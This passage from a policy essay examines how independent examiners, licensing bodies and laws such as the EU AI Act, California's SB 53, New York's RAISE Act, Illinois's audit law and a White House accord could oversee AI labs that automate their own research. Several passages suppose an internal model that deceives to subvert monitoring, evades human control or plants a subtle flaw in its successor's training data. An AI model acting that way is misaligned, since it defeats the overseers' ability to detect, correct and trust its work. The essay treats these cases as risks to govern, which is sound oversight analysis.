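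The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. This is hard to check but plausible. Employees who don't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so their safest course is to tell examiners as little as possible.

A lab could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell an examiner, and by letting someone outside management review any alleged breach before the company dismisses anyone for it. Brundage and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and legal protection for auditing done in good faith. That protection would have to cover employees who answer an auditor's questions as well as the auditor.

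### Licensed private regulators

All the arrangements so far are voluntary, so a company can end them. METR has proposed telling the public more about the risk that people lose control of AI while companies are developing it. In its 2025 advice to the American government, METR recommended measuring how far the leading developers had automated their research. It also advised the government to prepare to require reports on large training runs and outside oversight of companies' safety plans, in case these became justified.

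Private bodies, rather than the government, could examine AI developers. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Hadfield and Clark (2026) want governments to require developers to have government-licensed private regulators check their compliance. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, makes a similar proposal in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He compares the labs' safety policies to company accounts that nobody audits. He doubts that officials could write good safety standards at present, so his private bodies, overseen by federal agencies, would start by verifying that labs do what they have publicly said they do.

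This would be a real but limited improvement. A body that verified only a lab's promises would not check whether staff understood the agents' work unless the lab had promised that they would.

A licence limits who may act as an examiner, but someone must still match examiners to labs. The simplest method is to let each lab choose from a list of licensed bodies, which leaves the lab with a good deal of influence. An agency could assign examiners instead. Ball also suggests a route that needs no new law, in which an insurer covers some of a lab's legal liability only if the lab passes verification. The insurer would want a strict examiner, since it pays for accidents. But it pays only up to the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times that limit or a thousand times.

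Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at level 3. Tech Policy Press has published a plan for AI companies to pay into a shared fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help set up. Labs would then not pay their own examiners directly. However, the Forum probably shouldn't decide who gets the money, because the Forum belongs to the companies, and Frontier Model Forum (2025) treats outside assessments as a supplement to the companies' own work, to be used "where appropriate".

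Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new non-profit body would inspect audits and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards.

### Whether examiners would compete to be lenient

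If labs can choose their examiners, the examiners have a reason to go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues note that this problem has recurred in other industries, and Ball lists industry capture among the ways his proposal could fail.

A simple calculation shows when the threat of losing a licence would be enough to prevent it. Suppose one lab provides a fraction *d* of an examiner's income and will leave if it gets a bad report. An honest examiner then loses *d*. A lenient one keeps the client but has a chance *p* that the licensing body finds out and strikes it off, which costs it all its income. If only money matters, honesty pays when

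*p* > *d*

An examiner that gets half its income from one lab will be honest only if the licensing body catches more than half of lenient reports. If the lab provides a tenth of its income, catching more than a tenth is enough. Financial auditors already treat getting more than 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client as a sign of too much dependence. Frontier AI has so few companies that staying under these limits would be hard. An examiner with six equal clients and no other work would get about 17% of its income from each.

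The best reply to the objection is therefore to stop labs from choosing their examiners. If the licensing body assigns examiners and a lab can't dismiss them, an examiner loses nothing by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of losing the licence makes leniency not worth the risk. The calculation also leaves out reputation and conscience, which clearly matter. METR said publicly that it was plausible Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, when the company's report said otherwise. But METR depends on labs for access, so a lab that disliked its findings could still punish it by withholding access, even if the lab had never paid it.

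An examiner also has a conflict of interest if a client might one day buy it, because the prospect of a fortune is an obvious reason to stay on good terms with that client. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, which counts in Goodfire's favour. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and would require a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a lab.

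The people designing the system have interests in it too. *Frontier AI Auditing* has authors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all do the audits. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, once led policy work at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. According to Fortune (2026), AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI insurance and could benefit if insurers began to require audits. Ball disclosed a small stake in the same startup and an unpaid role advising AVERI. Their proposals may still be good, since few people outside this circle know enough to write them, but these interests are a reason to let a public body approve the final standards.

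Labs can afford strict examiners. Ball estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average. At 0.1%, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay $10 million a year, which should cover a level 3 audit. Finding enough qualified people will be harder. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement that METR and similar groups feel "woefully under-resourced" and are struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. With so few examiners, a licensing body would hesitate to revoke an examiner's licence, because there might be nobody to take over the work.

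## Laws and official commitments that reach AI used inside a lab

A lab that invites an examiner in can restrict what the examiner sees or end the arrangement, unless a law prevents it. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, and California, New York and the European Union also have laws that cover some of the AI a company uses internally. In September 2026, six companies made similar promises to the White House, but those are voluntary.

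None of these texts requires a person to understand the research that AI systems do for a lab, or to approve it.

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it reach models before release? | Does it mention automated AI research? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, if the company will release the model; disputed if it won't | Only in passing, as models "training other models" | The European Commission's AI Office |
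| EU Code of Practice | Companies choose whether to sign | Yes | Yes | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No, only "internal use" | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | No, only internal use | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's Public Act 104-0538 | From 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 | Yes | No, only "internal use" | A yearly auditor, a state agency and the attorney general |
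| White House accord | No | Yes | No | An auditor and a board committee, both chosen by the company |

### Europe's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a "high-risk" system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Someone who could do all of this with a lab's research agents would have much of what they need to control them.

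But the duty depends on what people use a system for. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that the Act has its roots in product-safety law. Its high-risk list covers safety components of regulated products and fields such as hiring, education and policing, where a bad decision can harm a particular person. Building AI models isn't on the list. Article 14 would apply if a lab's Dublin office used a model to rank job applicants, but not if it used the same model to rank designs for the model's successor.

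A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, the kind frontier labs build. Makers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks" throughout a model's life, including before release. The Act is unclear on whether this duty also applies to a model the company never releases.

Pistillo finds a reasonable case that the Act can reach internal use. It applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the Union, which includes supplying a system "for own use". If supplying a system just means making it available, a lab supplies one when it gives its European staff access. The Act also applies to models that a company places on the market. That seems to require a customer, but the Commission's guidelines list a model used for "internal processes" as an example. One of the Act's explanatory recitals narrows this by excluding purely internal processes that aren't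 essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect anyone's rights. A lab would have trouble arguing that a model is inessential if it writes most of the code for the lab's next product.

The Act's exceptions matter more for automated research. They cover AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reconciles these provisions by reading the Act as applying from the first internal deployment, unless scientific research is the system's only purpose. On that reading, the Act would cover a research model that also drafts contracts for the legal department, but might exempt one built only to do AI research, even though there is more reason to watch it. To claim the exemption, the lab would still have to argue that developing a commercial product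 is scientific research, which is doubtful.

It is also unclear what counts as use "in the Union". A lab that gave access only to its staff in California might stay outside the Act until it released something in Europe.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models deals with research automation much more directly. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. They also report how they use each model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. They may continue development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable.

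These reports could show the AI Office early on how much a lab depends on its own models, but a high-level outline of six months' work won't reveal much if the lab finishes a new model every six weeks. The company also makes the first judgement about which risks are acceptable, and these measures don't require the people making that judgement to understand what the agents have done.

### Internal use under three state laws

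The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company counts as a developer once it starts a training run intended to exceed that computing threshold, so the law can apply long before there is a product.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

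The law lets the company decide what goes in its framework. A lab could write that its agents may start training runs without anyone's approval, and it would comply as long as it did what it had written. Having to publish that rule is some deterrent. But the summaries about internal use are confidential, and the company has to publish a report on a model only when it makes that model available to outsiders.

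SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also fits research automation badly. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have helped to make a weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". That phrase describes one kind of disaster and doesn't require anyone to provide oversight. If a team gradually stops understanding its agents' work, there is no incident until something goes badly wrong.

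The incident-reporting rules have a similar gap. Suppose staff discover that an internal model put a subtle flaw into its successor's training data, and nobody has been harmed. The company must report this within 15 days only if the model used deception to subvert the company's controls or monitoring, and did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The company could decide in good faith that the flaw didn't meet these conditions.

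Late amendments to the bill narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and removed risk assessments for models that developers use internally, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final text still requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal use, which is a weaker duty than carrying out an assessment the state has specified. Another Assembly analysis describes a draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030.

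SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that nobody on her team reads the agents' code any more may not qualify. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to an outside examiner such as METR. That is a serious omission given the dismissals at OpenAI.

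New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and public reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but gives the state stronger means of enforcing them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's financial regulator will have broad power to write rules as well as enforce the law. The regulator could perhaps use that power to specify what a framework must contain about internal use. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must also file a statement before they develop a frontier model in New York, and developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The statement covers who owns and runs the company, so the state learns whom to contact but very little about the research.

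The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes the audit requirement that California dropped. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows its framework and meets its reporting duties. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published, and must assess the company's internal controls in detail.

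The audit improves on the voluntary examinations of 2026 because a company can't refuse it. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and may forbid it to take notes or remove documents. The public sees a redacted report. The audit clause also entitles the state's emergency agency and attorney general only to a redacted copy, though the Act's confidentiality rules cover any full copy they may obtain. The auditor measures the company against its own framework, so it would have to ask whether researchers understand their agents' work only if the company had promised in that framework that they would.

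### What a violation would cost

In California, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill, according to AI Law Wiki. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

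A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour. A fine of 3% of that revenue would be $300 million. If the lab thought California had only a one-in-ten chance of discovering a violation, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would be $100,000, far less than a few days' delay to a large training run would cost. The American fines alone therefore give a large lab little reason to slow down, though they could add up if a court counted many violations, and a company that sells shares has other reasons to avoid an official finding that it misled the public.

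Enforcement also depends on someone being able to tell that a lab has broken its own rules. Within a day of OpenAI releasing GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, the Midas Project accused the company of violating SB 53. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, uses the argument that followed to illustrate what happens when a law makes companies follow ambiguous policies and no trusted body exists to interpret them.

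### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

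1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and ensure that models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

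The first layer covers training, so it reaches inside the lab. It would apply to a model that tampered with its successor's data, at least if the controls could detect the tampering. But a lab could have all four layers and still let agents run research that no employee understood.

The accord set no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim for the board committee's first compliance review.

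All of this is still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The accord also doesn't specify how deep the audit must go, so it would help if each company stated which of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels it had commissioned.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the task force has no new rules to enforce. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force is setting up a system for labs to give early warning of hacks and other incidents, and has asked the president's science advisers for a report that will cover "model control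 and accountability". That report would be a natural place to address automated research.

Other federal arrangements focus on a model's release, so they miss what it does inside the lab before then. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let officials evaluate new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). An executive order in June created a voluntary review period but gave the government no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September a coalition asked Trump to release the still-confidential framework for these reviews, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

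The accord's advantage is speed, though the companies can abandon their promises just as quickly. They are to have auditors about three months after signing the accord, while Illinois's audits begin almost 18 months after the governor signed the law.

### Whether to legislate now

Ball doubts that officials could write good standards yet and thinks an attempt would probably make safety practices worse. He also expects advanced AI to change which safeguards are possible and which are desirable, so rules written now could lock in the wrong ones. He acknowledges that when he wrote in early 2026, no rule required labs to test or explain AI systems that other AI systems had engineered, and the public mostly had to trust the labs. He sees it as partly a strength that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the details to the labs.

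Recent lawmaking gives Ball some support. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", and the legislature had to amend it. Early drafts of the New York and California laws required audits without specifying who was qualified to perform them or who would judge the auditors. Ball thinks the legislatures were probably right to remove those provisions.

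Illinois has since answered some of his questions. Its auditors must have relevant technical experience and no financial interest in the company. But the Act also requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and frontier AI safety has nothing comparable to the accounting rules behind a financial audit, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the standard themselves.

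The first argument for binding duties is that companies can easily withdraw a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. A law removes much of the pressure to do so among the companies it covers, because their competitors there must follow it too. The California Legislature also found that voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The Illinois bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, which shows that binding duties can win political support.

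The time a law takes to come into force is an argument both for waiting to set detailed technical standards and for setting them early. If AI is improving at twice its old pace, then between the signing of the Illinois law and its first audits, a lab will make as much progress as it used to make in about three years. A detailed standard written at the start would probably be out of date when it took effect. But if a legislature waited until the right standard was obvious, it would need another year or more to put it into force, and the lab's AI would have changed again by then.

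Ball's objection is strong against rules about technique, such as which tests a model must pass or how a lab should train it. It is much weaker against requirements that a named person make certain decisions, or that a company keep records and tell the government how much of its research is done by AI, because officials can write those without predicting the technology. Ball expected the time for independent verification to come within "the coming year or two", and most of the first year has passed. It is probably better to legislate now for records, reports and named decision-makers, and to leave technical standards to bodies that can revise them quickly.

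### What a duty on research automation could require

IDAIS's red line on self-improvement is close to such a duty, but it binds no company or government. Other published proposals supply most of what a statute would need:

| Part | What a law could require | Related proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The duty begins when a company first uses a frontier model to develop a more capable one | SB 53 covers internal use; the EU Code names research automation |
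| Decision | A named person decides before agents start a large training run, change how the company scores results, or put a new model to work on its successor | IDAIS's requirement of human approval and assistance |
| Understanding | That person's team can explain the work to an independent examiner, who picks samples without warning | Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits |
| Waiting | The company studies a new model for 60 to 90 days before using it for capabilities research, and an agency can extend the wait | Amodei's proposed law |
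| Records | The company logs every job on its chips, where agents can't alter the logs | Dean and Larsen's compute accounts |
| Reports | The government receives confidential figures on the share of research AI does, the pace of progress and defects found later | Chan and colleagues' metrics |
| Remedy | Work that fails an examination stops until the company has fixed the problem | Bodkin and colleagues' rules on failed audits |

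If a manager approves 40,000 lines of new training code after reading one page about them, her company complies with SB 53 as long as its framework allows this. Under the duty in the table, her approval would satisfy the rule on decisions, but her team would fail if an examiner chose that change and nobody could explain how it worked. The examiner might well choose a different change, but the rule would still give the company a reason to make sure that somebody understands each one.

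A legislature could enact these measures in stages. It could start with records, reports and named decisions, because labs already keep some of this information and the rules don't depend on settled science. The comprehension audits should have their trial before any law depends on them. Ball also warns that outside verification could become box-checking with little benefit.

An order to stop work would matter more to a lab than a $1 million fine, so officials might hesitate to issue one. A mistaken order could delay a company by weeks while it is competing closely with others. A law could limit an order to the affected project and guarantee a quick appeal. A federal law would be better than a state one, because a lab can move some of its work out of a state more easily than out of the country. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace the state rules with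 stronger or weaker ones.

A law that imposed a waiting period would also have to define when small updates add up to a new model. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with the original training, toward its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A waiting rule could count computing the same way and require a new wait whenever the updates since the last one had used, for example, a tenth as much computing as the original training. As labs found more efficient methods, they could improve a model further without reaching that limit, so an agency would have to lower it from time to time. California could adapt an existing process for this, since its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update SB 53's definition of a frontier model.
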